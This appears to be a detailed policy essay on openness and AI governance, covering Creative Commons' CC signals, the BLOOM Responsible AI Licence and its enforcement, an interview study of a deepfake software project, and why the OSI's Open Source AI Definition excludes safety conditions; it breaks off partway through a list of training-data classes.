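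A signal might have legal effect where the steward holds the copyright, but otherwise it depends on developers' goodwill. Creative Commons described the project as "defining manners for machines". It expected many developers to comply, because most had respected robots.txt for years without being forced to, and because developers who ignore creators' wishes may find that people stop publishing the material they need. The second reason gives each company only a weak incentive, since a company that takes the data gets all of the benefit now and shares the later loss with every other developer. Compliance with robots.txt has also worsened. *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use and Protect the Commons* (Macpherson and Tumadóttir, 2026) cites a finding that 30% of web scrapes violate its explicit instructions.

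### From a request to a contract

More than 800 people attended the launch webinar, according to *Chime on your thoughts on CC Signals*, a discussion among open educators. Hundreds then sent comments, and Creative Commons' *We Asked, You Answered* (2025) openly reports the criticism. Many thought the proposal legitimised AI training without protecting creators, and asked why it had no opt-out of its own. Others doubted that companies that ignored copyright and robots.txt would respond to a polite request. Creative Commons also conceded that the draft did not meet the needs of individual artists, because it had designed the signals for large datasets.

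Some critics thought Creative Commons was asking too little of AI developers, but Stephen Downes, who had criticised the 2024 assembly before it began, thought it should not ask for payment at all. He complained that the signals turned sharing into a transaction and let users "pretend there's some law" against AI use. He also noted that they had no exception for non-commercial use.

Creative Commons had planned to release an alpha version of CC signals in November 2025. In December it was instead running pilots, described in its *CC Signals* (2025). One pilot with the dataset-sharing platform Mozilla Data Collective was to test ways of making the signals legally enforceable. By April 2026 Creative Commons had accepted its critics' main point, writing in its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) that signals without enforcement "do not meaningfully shift power".

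Creative Commons considered rewriting its licences but decided against it. The licences cover only copyright and related rights, and people who find a work under one need to know that only the standard terms apply. Disagreement within the community was another obstacle. Some members regard any attempt to control AI uses that fall outside copyright as "a betrayal", while others regard it as "an imperative". A separate tool lets the second group try to influence those uses without changing the licences the first group relies on.

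Creative Commons worked on the new tool during 2026. After a workshop in London, it decided to test the tool with a few stewards of large collections before offering it to everyone. In early November it met potential early adopters in Chicago, with participants from the Wikimedia Foundation, Cambridge University Press and Assessment, the Munch Museum and several other institutions. Creative Commons' *Advancing CC Signals* (2026) now describes the first CC signals tool as a standard contract for organisations that offer bulk access to their collections, for example through a dataset download. An alpha version is due in early 2027.

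With such a contract, a reader could still copy a single article under its licence, but an AI company that wanted the entire archive in one download would have to accept further conditions. A contract binds only the parties who agree to it, so a company that scraped the same articles from the website or found them in someone else's dataset could probably avoid the conditions. The contract should therefore work best for collections whose official download is much more complete or convenient than other copies.

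Attribution has turned out to be difficult to require. In May, Creative Commons wrote in *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) that attribution must become a requirement, and blamed its absence on AI developers' choices. In November, it accepted that nobody can generally trace a current language model's answer to a particular training source. Attribution remains practical in systems that look up documents before answering, because they can link to what they found.

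### The values that now limit free reuse

Creative Commons sets out its general position on AI on a web page, *Sharing in the Age of AI*, which it revised during 2026. In the June version, Creative Commons began its list of positions with "Ideas and facts belong to everyone", accepted that AI training can be lawful, and rejected a blanket stance for or against AI. By September it had removed all three points, and the list now begins with the claim that the dominant, profit-driven approaches to AI are causing harm. The removals don't show that Creative Commons has renounced those points, but the emphasis has moved from the public's right to analyse works towards the people who made them.

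Both versions call for a new definition of "open" that accounts for the unequal power of companies and the commons. Creative Commons says that true openness means "equitable participation in shared knowledge", not a free-for-all. This describes an aim but gives no test, so two people could agree on the aim and still disagree about whether a given archive is open. The Open Source Definition, by contrast, lets a reader check a licence clause by clause.

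The other positions are more specific. Creative Commons says the people and communities who create and maintain the data should have the power to set the rules for AI, which it calls community-led governance. It also calls for reciprocity, meaning that those who benefit most from the commons must give something back. It opposes "the use of AI tools that harm people" and does not support the use of open data by AI companies that fail to reduce their environmental impact. A licence with that environmental condition would break the Open Source Definition's rule against discriminating between users, but Creative Commons states the condition as a policy position and has not added it to its licences.

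Two arguments support these limits on reuse. The first is that creators and communities deserve a say in what others do with their work, which puts another value ahead of free reuse in some cases. The second is that without conditions, people will stop sharing, so "conditional access is better than no access", in the words of the April update. Someone who cares only about openness could accept the second argument, because limiting some access now would preserve more of it later.

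Tumadóttir's stated goal, a commons in which openness, agency, reciprocity and the public interest "can coexist", does not rank the four values. In practice, the organisation would let creators' wishes limit large-scale commercial use, but it wants public-interest uses to override those wishes. This ranking can conflict with community-led governance. Suppose a museum holds recordings of a community's sacred songs, and a university wants to train a non-commercial speech model on them. The exception for public-interest uses favours the university, while community-led governance allows the community to refuse. The Collective Intelligence Project's *AI and the Commons* reports that some voters in 2023 feared AI would override community norms around sacred knowledge.

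Nearly all the harms listed on the page concern fairness, consent or accountability: lost livelihoods, exploited labour, unacknowledged sources, pollution, concentrated power and a flood of poor content. Creative Commons opposes public and philanthropic funding for military and surveillance technologies, but says such uses of AI are outside its immediate scope. The page does not discuss biological or chemical weapons, or whether a developer should ever withhold a model because of what others might do with it.

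Downes had noticed the same gap before the signals existed. When Creative Commons reported that creators wanted to limit AI training, he replied that he would be more concerned about the use of content to create weapons or undermine social good. Creative Commons explained that the 2025 signals were not meant to restrict the types of AI training or use, so they could not have expressed that preference. Credit + Open could even have made such a danger worse. If a chemistry archive had applied it, and the volunteers in the earlier example had trained their model on that archive, they would have had to release the model, along with its recipe for a banned poison, to honour the signal.

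### Whether conditions shrink the commons

The main objection to Creative Commons' new direction is that every condition on reuse makes the commons smaller and often harms people other than AI companies. Creative Commons itself gives examples. The Association for Computing Machinery, which publishes computing research, now recommends a licence that forbids commercial use and adapted versions, which hinders human collaboration. News publishers that block automated visitors also keep out archivists. X's decision to charge for access to its data hurt researchers. For individual works, Creative Commons still advises people to choose the most flexible licence that suits their goals. Hollich (2026) writes in *Keeping the Internet Human*, a training presentation for the organisation, that stricter licences hamper human users "while doing little to prevent AI usage".

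Downes adds that if open material becomes unavailable for training, only companies that can pay for licences will build AI, and open AI will be impossible. Some experts at the London workshop also disagreed with the plan for new legal tools. Creative Commons' *Takeaways from a London Workshop on CC Signals* (2026) warns that such tools "could go too far" in meeting creators' demands and leave the commons worse off.

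Creative Commons replies that existing barriers do so much damage because they treat all machine use alike. It proposes more conditions for heavy bulk users and none for public-interest uses. It has also asked the Internet Engineering Task Force to include exceptions for public-interest uses in its standard for AI opt-outs, so that libraries could still preserve and analyse material and non-profit researchers could still study it.

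The reply is sound if somebody can say which uses are in the public interest, but Flynn's doubt about separating scientific from commercial use applies here too. A start-up that makes textbooks readable for blind students is both commercial and useful. A non-profit could take a collection without conditions and publish it as a dataset that any company could use to train a model. A contract could forbid republication to prevent this, but that would also stop researchers from sharing the data they had worked on, which is one of the things the exception is meant to protect.

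The contract's effect on the commons will also depend on who adopts it. The commons will grow if institutions use the contract to offer, on conditions, collections they were about to close, and shrink if they use it to restrict collections they would have shared freely. The Chicago participants may include both kinds of institution, since the Wikimedia Foundation already lets anyone copy Wikipedia, while Cambridge University Press sells many of its books. Creative Commons has only "early indications" that the commons is shrinking, and it cannot know before the trial whether a standard contract would persuade anyone to keep a collection open.

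### What came from the assemblies

The Collective Intelligence Project states that Creative Commons developed its seven principles for regulating AI from the summit vote. This appears to be a mistake. Open Future's *CC community statement on "Making AI work for Creators and the Commons"* (2023) traces the principles to the separate workshop and to conversations over the following days. One of the workshop's hosts published the statement soon after the summit.

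CC signals are more likely to have come from the vote, since two of the three groups supported preference signals. However, Creative Commons had also discussed AI at several other conferences that year, and in its 2024 paper it credited "community consultations" without singling out the summit, so the vote was probably one influence among several. The vote was probably also one of several influences on Creative Commons' work on traditional knowledge, which the Equitable Benefit Seekers had made their priority. Vézina and Harris (2026) announced in *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Data* that Creative Commons had published recommendations in September 2026 with Local Contexts, an organisation that supports Indigenous communities' control over their heritage and data.

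The assemblies had less influence on the later decisions. Creative Commons says it moved towards enforceable terms because of the response to its 2025 draft. Its call to redefine openness is consistent with the 2024 vote on restrictions on sharing, but the organisation does not cite that vote as a reason, and neither assembly voted on a new definition.

Creative Commons has gone further on public-interest exceptions than the voters supported. Only the smallest group at the summit, about four people, favoured non-commercial AI training in the public interest, and in 2024 fewer than half of the voters agreed that the law must allow it. The organisation may still be right to insist on the exceptions, since researchers and archivists bear much of the harm when collections close. But it has to defend them on those grounds, because neither assembly gave it a mandate.

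## Licences that forbid harmful uses, and a deepfake project without one

Creative Commons is working on conditions for the data that goes into AI models. BigScience, a volunteer research collaboration, released its finished model, BLOOM, in 2022 under a licence that forbade thirteen kinds of use. That year, researchers published interviews with people involved in an open-source program for making deepfakes, videos that show one person's face on another person's body. The program's licence allowed every use, so its developers looked for other ways to discourage abuse.

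### The idea behind Responsible AI Licences

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) argued that developers who wanted to share a model but worried about misuse had few good options. Ethical guidelines were hard to enforce, and legislation was slow. A developer could hold a model back, as OpenAI did when it first published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, but that also kept it from people who would have used it well. A licence could give everyone the model and forbid only particular uses.

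The proposed restrictions covered accidental harm as well as deliberate misuse. Contractor and colleagues suggested a clause forbidding the use of a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States to make forecasts for anywhere else. They also described an image-captioning model that always produces a caption, even for kinds of objects that were not in its training data. Its licence could forbid using it to describe scenes to visually impaired people, because a wrong caption might endanger them.

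Supporters call these Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs. An OpenRAIL lets people freely use, change and redistribute a model, subject to the licence's restrictions, while a ResearchRAIL allows only research.

### BigScience's charter and licence

Hugging Face, which runs a popular website for sharing AI models, coordinated the BigScience project from May 2021 to July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and they used a French public supercomputer to train BLOOM, a language model that writes in 46 human languages. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) credits the project with pioneering licensing norms for open language models. A shared ethical charter guided the participants' choices. They organised themselves into 30 working groups, according to *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model.

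According to *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), participants developed the charter by discussing which values should guide the project and trying to reach consensus on their definitions. Specialists in ethics and law then revised the text, and any member who disagreed with a value had the right to object.

The charter names five values that matter for their own sake: inclusivity, diversity, reproducibility, openness and responsibility. It does not rank them, so openness and responsibility have equal standing. It appeals to the Confucian ideal of harmony, in which different parties coexist and the right balance depends on the context. For the model's release, the charter promises openness "taking into account the risks derived from the use of the model". It adds that nobody can predict every use, and leaves the details to the licence and the model card, a document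 that describes a model's abilities, tests and weaknesses.

BLOOM's model card warned that the model's output could look factual but be wrong, and that nobody should rely on it for critical decisions. The licence turned some of these warnings into prohibitions. The RAIL initiative, which promotes such licences and includes Contractor, helped to write BLOOM's. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion page on Hugging Face, the organiser yjernite attributes the licence to "several conversations between many of the BigScience participants". This account is weaker evidence of what the thousand researchers wanted than a vote would have been.

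The licence, dated 19 May 2022, forbids people to use BLOOM or any model derived from it:

- to break any applicable law;
- to exploit or harm children, harass or defame people, impersonate them, or spread personal information that could be used to harm them;
- to spread verifiable falsehoods in order to harm others, or to spread any text without saying clearly that a machine generated it;
- to manipulate people by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways likely to cause harm;
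- to discriminate against people because of legally protected characteristics, or harm them because of their social behaviour or personality;
- to make fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights;
- to give medical advice or interpret medical results;
- to generate information for use in the justice system, law enforcement, or immigration and asylum processes.

The list does not mention weapons or war. In most countries, the ban on illegal uses would cover making a banned poison, but the law already forbids that. If the volunteers with the chemistry model had published it under this licence, they would have broken the open-source rule against restricting fields of use, and anyone willing to ignore the terms could still have obtained the recipe.

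The licence's restrictions are meant to follow the model wherever it goes. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a derived model must supply a copy of the licence and write the restrictions into their own agreement with the next user. Derived models include versions of BLOOM that somebody has trained further and new models trained on BLOOM's output to behave similarly. Offering a model over the internet counts as passing it on. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free software licence, works similarly, except that it requires people to pass on the four freedoms.

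BigScience applied these terms only to the model. It released the code used to develop BLOOM under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence with no use restrictions. It also asked the model's users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version, and reserved a right to restrict misuse remotely, but it cannot do this with downloaded copies.

### From download to breach

Suppose a software firm downloads BLOOM, trains it further on medical correspondence and supplies it to the clinic that wants to summarise patients' letters. BLOOM's model card places medical settings and reliable summaries outside the model's intended scope, but the licence does not forbid summarising letters, so the firm is probably within its terms. The firm then publishes its modified model with the restrictions attached. A second firm downloads that model and builds an app that tells patients what their blood tests mean.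 The second firm has breached the ban on interpreting medical results, even though it has never dealt with BigScience.

Contractor and colleagues explain that the owner of the rights, or someone the owner appoints, has to enforce a licence by suing for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property. BLOOM's licence names the licensor as "the participants of BigScience". A few of them might sue, but they would have to learn about the app, show which rights they hold and pay lawyers. The first firm could sue the second over any agreement between them, but it may have no reason to. A patient misled by the app is not a party to any of these agreements and would probably have to rely on medical or consumer law, which applies whatever the licence says.

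The restrictions may also be lost when developers build a model into an application. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive clauses by choosing a permissive licence, one that allows almost any use. If the first firm had done this, the second would have seen no ban on medical uses. The first firm would have broken BigScience's terms, but it is less clear that the second would have done anything wrong.

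The answer depends partly on whether copyright protects model weights. If it does, the first firm could not grant a permission it did not have, and the second firm would be infringing without knowing it. If it does not, BigScience has only a contract, which the second firm never agreed to. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, think copyright probably does not cover weights, because they are functional. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, also doubt that it does, because copyright requires a human author, but they note that no court has settled the question. They add that American courts have been reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, unless users had adequate notice of them.

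### How deepfake developers saw their responsibility

In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) studied a deepfake project with no use restrictions. An anonymous Reddit user had posted a face-swapping program, and the project's founder copied it to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Later leaders rewrote it and released it under the GPL. Widder and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, almost all of it depicting famous women.

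Widder and colleagues interviewed eleven people, most for about an hour. All were men, and most were from the United States and Europe. They included developers, moderators, people who helped users with technical problems, and hobbyist and professional users. A project leader posted the invitation on the group's chat server. The researchers chose this project because it had taken a public stand against misuse, and they warn against generalising from it to other open-source communities. The sample can show how people in such a project justify their work, but it leaves out the people who make abusive videos and the women who appear in them.

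Participants felt they had almost no power over later uses. One leader said "we can't do anything about" the freedom to use the software, and another participant said the GPL allowed no "takesies-backsies". This was largely right by the time of the interviews, because changing the licence would have required the consent of many anonymous contributors. But the leader who regretted the lack of control had helped to choose the GPL. A moderator thought giving up open source would "kill the project", because fewer people would offer help and ideas.

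The GPL still allowed the developers to change the program itself, and they considered adding a filter to block pornographic images and a watermark to identify the videos as fake. The filter would not have made the program nonfree, because users could have removed it, but the leaders rejected it for the same reason. They expected somebody to copy the code without the filter, and thought users would then move to a version with no ethical rules or moderators. Some participants also felt that forcing restrictions on people would mean invading their computers.

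One participant disagreed. He thought most people who wanted to make abusive pornography cared only about the result, and that a restriction would stop many of them even if a good programmer could remove it. Widder and colleagues similarly argue that a tool's design can make some uses harder without making them impossible. But one skilled person could publish an unfiltered copy, so the effect would depend on how easily others could find it. The interviews cannot show how many people a filter would have deterred.

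Many participants also considered the technology inevitable. They said that if the project closed, people would use one of its rivals, and that a ban would drive development underground. When asked about a probable attempt to use the software to influence an election, a leader replied that those responsible would otherwise have used another program. This argument about marginal risk may be correct for any one contributor or project. But participants also took pride in making a difficult technology available to ordinary people. To the extent that they succeeded, they also made it available to abusers who could not have used the alternatives.

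Others compared the software to paint or Photoshop and argued that only the user was to blame for a harmful picture. A few thought spreading deepfakes widely would protect the public by teaching people to distrust video. This might help against fake news, but it does little for a woman in a pornographic deepfake, because the video can humiliate her even if every viewer knows it is fake.

The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke asks whether the justifications in the study are "comforting fictions" that separate programmers from the effects of their work. Widder and colleagues are more sympathetic, but they too think the developers had more choices than they recognised.

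### Rules for the community instead of the user

The project's leaders did use the powers they thought they had. They published a statement that the software was for ethical uses and not for swapping faces without consent. They banned explicit material from the project's forums, refused technical help to anyone making pornography, and expelled people who asked for it. One leader said refusing support was the "best" the project could do. Participants thought this was compatible with free software, because the freedom to run a program doesn't include a right to a volunteer's time. The project put openness first in its licence but gave priority to other values when deciding whom to help.

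The leaders did not apply these rules consistently. The program sent its developers crash reports, which sometimes revealed that a user was making pornography. One leader said he tried not to read those details, because the reports helped him improve the software and he could not stop people from using it anyway. Participants also disagreed about what was wrong. Some thought making pornography of a person without consent was acceptable as long as nobody shared it.

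The project adopted the rules partly because of outside pressure. Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had put its page behind a login, and the chat service Discord had banned some of its members. A leader said the public statements were a response to this treatment. He also removed pornographic images from the project's GitHub page and adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before it would lift the login restriction. The platforms could therefore change the project's behaviour without changing its licence. Leaders complained that a rival project, which linked directly to a pornographic website, had apparently escaped such measures.

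Some participants saw the difficulty of making a convincing deepfake as a safeguard, but project leaders were working to make the software easier to use and its results more realistic.

Widder and colleagues distinguish two sources of harm to explain why openness helped so little. Some harm comes from faults in the software, which outsiders can find when the code is open. One participant recalled a closed deepfake app whose author had hidden a program in it to mine cryptocurrency on users' computers. Other harm comes from software that works as intended, and reading the code does not reveal who is using it or for what. They think the project's rules had "clear effects", but they rely on what participants said about the developers' efforts and did not measure whether abuse fell.

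### The case against use restrictions

Licence terms can be too vague to guide anyone. Contractor and colleagues give the example of the licence for JSON, a widely used data format, which says that the software "shall be used for Good, not Evil". Most people can convince themselves that they comply. BLOOM's restrictions are more specific, but some cover too much. On BigScience's feedback page, a researcher objected that the duty to label machine-written text affected the whole field of linguistic steganography, which studies how to hide messages in ordinary-looking prose. The examples in the asylum clause concern officials who predict whether someone will commit fraud, but its wording could also stop a charity from using BLOOM to help refugees write their applications.

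Supporters of these licences reply that better drafting and standard clauses would help. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) recommends common wording, with room for extra terms in fields such as medicine. Researchers from that team also built an online tool that assembles a licence from ten compulsory clauses and fifteen optional ones. Standard wording saves people from reading a new licence for every model, but somebody still has to decide whether the charity's letter counts as a forbidden use.

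Use restrictions are also incompatible with some existing licences. Contractor and colleagues acknowledge that version 3 of the GPL forbids adding restrictions when passing on code, so a developer cannot put a ban on surveillance into a program that includes somebody else's GPL code. BigScience avoided this problem by licensing its code and model separately. Separate licences do not address Stallman's worry about a system built from hundreds of components, each with its own bans. Common wording would partly address it, because a user who complied with one licence would then comply with most of the others.

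Enforcement is weak even where the terms are clear. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a blog post on the general version of BLOOM's licence, points out that lawyers are expensive and can recover only what the offender has. A successful lawsuit may produce only a promise to stop. The post concedes that terms which sometimes fail can still be worth having, but questions what developers expect these terms to achieve. Contractor and colleagues accept that a lone developer would struggle against a large corporation, and suggest that volunteers could publish lists of violations and find lawyers who will work for free.

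Their better reply is that many companies will comply without a lawsuit. Corporate lawyers check the licences of the software their companies use and avoid terms that might lead to litigation. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide*, written for the Korean company's own developers, shows this happening. It lists the prohibited uses, explains that derived models must carry the same restrictions, and tells staff building a service on a language model to consult the company's open-source office.

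This kind of compliance protects against some harms much better than others. A telephone company might well drop a plan for a medical chatbot after reading the licence. An anonymous man making pornography of a neighbour has no legal department checking his compliance, and the licence gives him no new reason to stop. Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open image generators, provides a rough test because its licences contain restrictions that would cover such pictures. People have used the models to make them anyway, and Henderson and Lemley found no case in which a model's creator had sued. Similar terms would probably have done little to prevent misuse of the deepfake project, although nobody knows how many people the Stable Diffusion licences deterred.

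Public authorities can act against harmful uses even when developers do not. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that used modified open models to create intimate images of people without their consent. The case relied on California law, so it did not need a licence that forbade the images.

Henderson and Lemley also object to private parties making these rules at all. They argue that restrictive terms discourage honest research and can suppress competition, and that statutes rather than "private fiat" should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. BigScience says in its licence that it "does not aim to impose its values on potential users", but the thirteen restrictions impose some of them. The consensus behind the charter gives participants much more reason to accept those values than it gives the refugee charity, which had no part in the discussion.

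Contractor and colleagues see licences as a supplement to legislation, for use while legislators catch up. They also suggest that people who contribute data to a model could vote on its restrictions, which would give more people a say in the rules but still leave out most of those affected. PEReN, a French government office that advises on digital regulation, prefers open models whose licences forbid unethical use. The California AI Transparency Act of 2024 goes further and answers the objection that licences let private parties make the rules, because here a legislature chose the rule. It requires some AI providers to include a licence term obliging licensees to keep the system's ability to mark content as AI-generated. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed that ability.

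### Use and enforcement since BLOOM

Restrictive licences have spread but remain a minority. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models carried use restrictions, while 61.5% had open-source licences. That 12% is nearly 80,000 models, about twice the 40,000 software and model repositories that the 2024 paper counted at the end of 2023. But restrictive licences seem to have become less common as a share of licensed models, since the earlier work put them at over 20%. The two studies may not have counted in exactly the same way.

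Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Counting downloads gives more weight to the models people use.

| Terms | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| Permissive licence | 61.4% |
| Use policy that the model's documentation mentions | 21.2% |
| of which: restrictions in the licence itself, as with Meta's Llama | 17.8% |
| of which: separate policy, as with Google's Gemma | 3.4% |

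The permissive group includes most of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, which make up 19.2% of the 500. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but neither the licences nor the model cards refer to it. Chae and colleagues think such a policy conflicts with the licence and may have no force, because Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights without those limits.

The restrictions that developers choose give some indication of what worries them. By May 2025 people had used the online licence tool to create 308 licences, and the most popular clauses were those against deception, illegal use and malicious software. Clauses on warfare and on death or injury were among the least popular. McDuff and colleagues think this is because users considered a text generator unlikely to cause these harms, not because they considered the harms minor. The most common type of licence was the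 ResearchRAIL, so many of the tool's users wanted tighter control than BigScience had wanted.

Developers had rarely done more than close an offender's account. Henderson and Lemley found in December 2024 that no model creator had sought damages or a court order for breach of its use restrictions. In May 2025 McDuff and colleagues wrote that courts had not yet tested the clauses, and that tools for detecting violations were "severely lacking". In 2026 Chae and colleagues still doubted whether the clauses could be enforced, and the court decisions they discuss concern ordinary software and websites.

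Compliance is poor even with much simpler terms. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 462 models and datasets that major organisations had released under permissive licences, which ask for little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. Only seven had both. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found that more than a third of the items it examined declared no licence. A restriction on use cannot bind many people if developers do not pass on the licence that contains it.

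Major developers have both added and dropped use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues report that Stable Diffusion began with use restrictions, switched to an open-source licence and then returned to restrictions. They also report that the Chinese company DeepSeek restricted uses of its V3 model but released R1 under the permissive MIT licence. Chae and colleagues instead report that DeepSeek applies its own restrictive licence to its main models and the MIT licence to smaller models trained to imitate them. Anyone who wants to use a DeepSeek model therefore has to check the licence for that release.

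Ai2 first released Dolma, the training data for its Olmo models, under a licence that limited how people could use it, then switched to one that mainly requires attribution. The change allowed Ai2 to release Olmo under Apache 2.0. McDuff and colleagues suggest that developers hesitate to add clauses restricting use because these are neither standardised nor tested in court, so a developer who adds them takes on legal uncertainty without knowing how much protection they will give.

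## Why the Open Source AI Definition leaves safety out

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024. A model such as BLOOM, whose licence forbids particular uses, does not qualify. The definition also sets no safety requirements. Early drafts explained this in a short paragraph on ethics, which the OSI moved to a separate FAQ page about five months before it published the final text.

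### Who wrote the definition and who decided

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) began studying the question in 2022 with a series of podcasts and panel discussions. The speakers included people who had studied or proposed limits on harmful uses, such as Widder, who led the deepfake study, and Contractor, who helped propose Responsible AI Licences. In 2023 Contractor and McDuff also took part in a webinar on whether such licences should count as open source. The OSI reports that one question still open after the first round was which policies would "protect individuals and society as a whole from harm". The OSI had therefore heard the case for use restrictions before drafting began.

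The organisation first proposed to finish the definition in 2025. Its partners thought this too slow, because companies were already misusing the term "open source AI" and European regulators might write a definition without them. The board set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that developers, deployers, users and people affected by AI support the definition, and that some existing systems meet it.

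The work went through four stages:

- In October and November 2023, participants in workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted the four freedoms to AI.
- In February and March 2024, four working groups with 32 listed members each studied one system (Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV) and voted on which components a developer must share.
- From May to July 2024, volunteers tested the drafts on 13 systems. Most could not finish, because they could not find the necessary documents.
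- In October 2024, 18 experts met in Paris to discuss training data. They included Tarkowski of Open Future and Tumadóttir of Creative Commons. The OSI did not make the definition wait for their recommendations, and published it 17 days later.

The working groups included employees of Meta, Google, Microsoft, Intel and Samsung, along with academics, Contractor, and members of women's machine-learning groups in Ghana and Botswana. Do Big Good, a firm the OSI hired to run the process, had sought out people from poorer countries and other groups with little influence over technical standards. Anyone could comment on the drafts in a public forum or attend regular online meetings.

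The Open Source Initiative's page about the process, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, explains how the organisers counted the working groups' votes. A component was "required" if it received more than twice the average number of votes per component, and "likely required" if it received between 1.5 and 2 times the average. This method measures how popular a component is compared with the others. If every member had voted for every component, each would have received the average number of votes, and none would have been required.

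Training datasets were rated "maybe required". The OSI says it "arbitrarily" set the cutoff for required components above them, to test whether a definition that didn't require them would still exclude systems such as Llama.

Members voted only on whether people needed each component of an AI system to use, study, modify or share it, so they could not vote on safety proposals such as a ban on surveillance. They rated model cards, which describe a model's weaknesses, as "likely not required", and version 1.0 does not require them.

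The board made the final decision. The organisers had aimed for endorsements from at least five representatives of each of six stakeholder groups. One group was "subjects", meaning people affected by an AI system they did not choose to interact with, such as someone refused a loan. The list of supporters at the launch had only two organisations under that heading, the Digital Public Goods Alliance and OpenForum Europe, both of which promote open technology. The OSI also estimated that nearly all its volunteers were subjects, which puts engineers who build models in the same group as women whose faces appear in pornographic deepfakes.

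### How the statement on ethics left the definition

In the early drafts of the definition, the OSI put ethics under the heading "Out of scope issues". It wrote that the definition did not explain how to develop and deploy a system that is "ethical, trustworthy or responsible, although it doesn't prevent it". The surrounding wording changed from draft to draft.

| Version | Date | Kind of AI systems the freedoms should help people build | Statement about discussions of ethics |
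|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0.2 | Before February 2024 | "fair, reliable, transparent, trustworthy, secure and safe" | What makes a system ethical "is a separate discussion" |
| 0.0.5 | February 2024 | "reliable and transparent" | "We support the efforts to discuss" responsible AI, including through regulation, "as a separate conversation" |
| 0.0.7.1 | About April 2024 | "reliable and transparent" | These efforts "are a separate conversation" |
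| 1.0 | October 2024 | None named | None |

Version 0.0.2 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* discussed safety more than any other version. It listed safe systems among the reasons for wanting the freedoms it proposed. It acknowledged that openness would not guarantee safety, but said it "won't be an impediment either". That claim is doubtful for a model that people can misuse, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. Version 0.0.2 also included a fifth freedom for users, to verify that a system gives the results it is supposed to.

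By version 0.0.5, the OSI had dropped the fifth freedom, the claim about impediments and the reference to safe systems. By version 0.0.7.1, the OSI no longer said it supported discussions of responsible AI and said only that they were separate.

A contributor to the OSI's forum wrote in *Open-washing and unspoken assumptions of OSS* that the statement on ethics stayed in the definition up to version 0.0.7 and then moved to the FAQ. The OSI dates version 0.0.7 to April 2024 and version 0.0.8 to May, so the move most likely happened in May. The contributor also thought participants already agreed to leave governance out of scope.

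The move did not change what developers had to do. In the FAQ, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) still says that the definition does not enforce ethical practices or stop developers from following them. It refers readers to the principles for trustworthy AI issued by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Drafters often keep explanations out of a definition, so the OSI may only have been tidying the text. But someone who reads only version 1.0 will not learn that a fully open system can still be dangerous.

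### Whether leaving safety out avoids a ranking

The FAQ states the OSI's conclusion only briefly, so the argument given here is a reconstruction. People can use a definition of open source to check whether they have certain freedoms. Whether anyone should build, release or use a system is a separate question, and the answer can be no even if the system is open. Lawmakers can decide that for both open and closed systems, and laws bind people who would ignore a licence. If the definition included ethical tests, people who disagreed about ethics would also disagree about which systems were open source.

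The argument works well for decisions about release. If the volunteers with the chemistry model publish its weights and code with a full account of the data, and let people use it for any purpose, the model is Open Source AI even though it can produce a recipe for a banned poison. But the definition does not require them to publish it. If they keep the model private for safety, the only consequence under the definition is that they cannot call it open source. A person could therefore accept all of version 1.0 and still think safety is more important than openness.

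If the volunteers instead publish the model on the condition that nobody uses it to make a banned weapon, it no longer qualifies as open source AI, no matter how grave the harm or how few honest users the condition would affect. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) describes a talk by Stefano Maffulli, then the organisation's executive director, who rejected the idea that openness is a spectrum. The organisation sees open source as a threshold that a system either meets or fails. The definition therefore gives openness strict priority over any value that a use restriction might protect.

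To protect openness, version 1.0 of the OSI's definition lets developers require that modified versions carry the same terms as the original, as the GPL does, but it doesn't let them add conditions that protect people from harm. A supporter could fairly reply that every definition excludes something, and that a restaurant can refuse to call a beef stew vegetarian without deciding whether people should eat beef. The two kinds of condition also differ, since the first leaves every use available. Even so, allowing only the first reflects a view of which value the name should protect.

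How much this matters depends on the advantages that come with the name. The OSI wrote the definition partly to guide legislators. In its 2025 report, it argues that usage limits contradict the reason for exemptions like those in the European Union's AI Act, which is that open models help research, innovation and economic growth. Its examples are limits on commercial use and on the number of users. These can keep out the businesses that the exemptions are meant to help, but the argument is weaker against BLOOM's ban on harassment, which would rarely prevent a business from using the model. If a legislature adopted the OSI's definition unchanged, a developer could lose a legal advantage by adding a safety clause, so the debate about definitions would no longer be separate from the one about ethics.

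### Where openness gives way to privacy and law

The OSI did let other considerations limit openness when it came to training data. Its FAQ divides data into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy and pass on, must be shared.
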